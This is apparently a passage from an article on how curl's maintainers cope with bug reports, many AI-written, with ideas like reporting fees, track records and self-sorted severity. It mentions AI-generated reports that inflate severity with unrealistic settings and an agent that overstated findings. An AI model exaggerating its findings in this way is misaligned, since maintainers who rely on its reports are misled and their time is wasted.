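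A reader commenting on Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 for each one that proves real. A sender who cared only about money would then need at least a 50 percent chance of being right. In early 2026, when about one report in 25 was real, the average sender would have lost $9.20 per report. In the spring, when 16 percent were real, the average loss would have been $6.80. If ordinary bugs had also counted as real, about 58 percent of reports would have qualified, and the average sender would have gained $1.60 per report.

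The fee would also discourage some useful reports. Someone who thought there was a 40 percent chance that they had found a dangerous flaw would lose $2 on average by reporting it. The maintainers would still want to hear from that person, just as air traffic controllers want to hear from a pilot who is only fairly sure that something is wrong.

Honest reporters pay nothing when maintainers judge them by their track record, but the maintainers have to know who they are dealing with. Most of curl's reporters are reporting to it for the first time, and many use pseudonyms. Companies are easier to remember. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider its participation in OSS Scanner if the findings remain so trivial, which gives Anthropic a reason to make the labels more accurate.

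A scanner's record can also mislead maintainers. The HIGH vulnerability in September also came from OSS Scanner, before curl had signed up for the service. Luna Tong, who works at Anthropic, reported it with a complete test environment in which the maintainers could watch the attack happen. If they had judged her report by the accuracy of the scanner's later labels, they would have put it near the end of the queue.

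Her test environment was a reproducer, a program that triggers the flaw. Stenberg asks every reporter for one. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of a report, and now it takes "just a prompt or two". Unlike a tailored job application, a reproducer is still useful when it is easy to make, because the maintainers can run it to see whether the flaw is there. It is much weaker evidence of severity, because many AI-written reports involve combinations of settings that no real program is likely to use, and a reproducer works just as well for those.

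Since October 26, curl has also had reporters sort their own claims by severity. They must post LOW and MEDIUM vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, and only HIGH and CRITICAL ones stay private while the team works on a fix. A reporter could mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because it is "basically unheard of" for reporters to understate a problem. Low reports were also the trustworthy ones in the experiment with an agent that wanted the job.

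A reporter who exaggerates now has to do extra work. If the maintainers find that a private report is below HIGH, as over 90 percent of submissions in recent years have been, they close it, make it public and ask the reporter to submit it again on GitHub. The penalty is mild, and an AI agent could resubmit the report in seconds. The maintainers would already have had to read it, and Stenberg doesn't expect public handling to reduce the work each report takes, though he hopes more people will share that work.
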